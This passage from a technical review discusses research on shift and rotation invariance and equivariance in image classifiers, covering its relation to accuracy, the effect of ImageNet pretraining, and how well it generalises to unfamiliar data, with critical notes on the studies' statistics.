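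Confidence may also produce part of the correlation. The survey measured changes in class probabilities, which respond less to the same change in the underlying scores when the classifier is confident. If a shift changes the difference between two class scores at a rate of 1, a probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when p is 0.6 but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. LEE squares these rates, so it is nearly 600 times smaller for the confident classifier. Accurate classifiers are often more confident, which would lower their LEE. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mixup and CutMix tend to make networks less confident, and the ResNeXt-50 trained with them still had a lower LEE.

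Bruintjes and colleagues looked for the same relationship inside their six networks. They found some correlation between accuracy and shift equivariance in the early and middle layers, and an almost perfect correlation in the final part. For rotation equivariance, they found little correlation with accuracy before global pooling.

Six networks are very few for estimating a correlation. If there were no relationship, the study's Spearman rank correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.45, and one would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The study tested five parts of each network, two transformations, and both invariance and equivariance, which makes 20 correlations, so about one would pass that threshold by chance. Two of the six networks are EfficientNets with very similar designs, which weakens the evidence further. The result for the final part agrees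 with the larger survey, but the correlations in the early and middle layers are only suggestive.

### Pretraining

Many developers start from weights learned on ImageNet instead of random weights. To see how this affects invariance, Kvinge and colleagues trained ResNet50, AlexNet, DenseNet121 and LeViT192 to classify ships in overhead photographs. They trained five copies of each from random weights and five from ImageNet weights. By the Euclidean latent-space score for C8, the networks trained from random weights were more invariant. The results were similar when they added reflections to the group, but by the softmax scores, neither set of networks was consistently more invariant.

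The gap in invariance between the pretrained networks and those trained from random weights narrowed slightly over the 10,000 training steps. The pretrained networks tended to become a little more invariant. The networks trained from random weights tended to become a little less so, unlike the digit networks, which had become more invariant as they trained. Kvinge and colleagues point out that most objects in ImageNet appear upright, so pretrained networks may have to learn rotation invariance afterwards. Networks trained from random weights may begin with simple invariant features and later replace some of them with features that separate the classes better. The pretrained networks were slightly more accurate, even though their latent spaces were less invariant.

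The score could also favour random starting weights for another reason. A pretrained network has features for distinguishing 1,000 kinds of object, and may keep many that are irrelevant to ships. If these features respond to rotation, they increase the share of the latent space's variance that rotation affects, and therefore the score, even though the new classifier does not have to use them. This explanation would fit the mixed results at the output, but testing it would require separating the directions the classifier uses from the rest.

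In one example of successful pretraining, Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer that had been pretrained to fill in missing parts of images and trained it further on digits at every angle. Its error rate on rotated test digits was 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for the early equivariant network of Cohen and Welling and 0.68% for the best equivariant design in the comparison. They treat accuracy as a good stand-in for invariance here because the test digits appear at every angle, but accuracy doesn't show whether the transformer's hidden layers were invariant.

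### Unfamiliar data

Invariance learned from examples carries over only partly to other kinds of images. Kvinge and colleagues tested their digit networks on digits with six levels of noise, blurred digits, digits with inverted brightness, unfamiliar alphabets and greyscale photographs. Both the ordinary and the C8-equivariant trained networks had much more invariant latent spaces than untrained ones, and the C8-equivariant networks were somewhat more invariant than the ordinary ones. Some of what the ordinary networks had learned from rotated digits therefore carried over. Kvinge and colleagues call the generalisation mild, and warn that apparent invariance on very different images may come from a network's insensitivity to them.

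Measured channelwise, the early layers of the trained ordinary networks were generally less equivariant on unfamiliar data than on digits, but the difference was negligible by the fifth block. Some of the early difference may come from the images themselves, because fine detail changes more under rotation than smooth areas do. But the scores of untrained networks stayed fairly constant across the datasets, so image detail probably isn't the whole explanation.

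Gruver and colleagues found a similar loss at the output of ImageNet classifiers. Shift error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images of tissue and retinas. The increase was about the same for convolutional networks and transformers. This is consistent with the advantage of built-in C8 equivariance, because ordinary convolutional networks are only approximately shift-equivariant, and aliasing disrupts that equivariance on any kind of image.

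Differences in confidence could also contribute to this result. A classifier is usually most confident on its training images, so its probabilities change least on them, even if the underlying scores are equally sensitive on all images. Quiroga and colleagues measured activations throughout the network and found no difference between training and test images for digits or CIFAR-10. Their networks and datasets were much smaller, so this isn't a direct test of the explanation. Measuring the ImageNet classifiers' scores before softmax, relative to how much those scores vary between images, would show how much of the loss of invariance remains without the effect of confidence.
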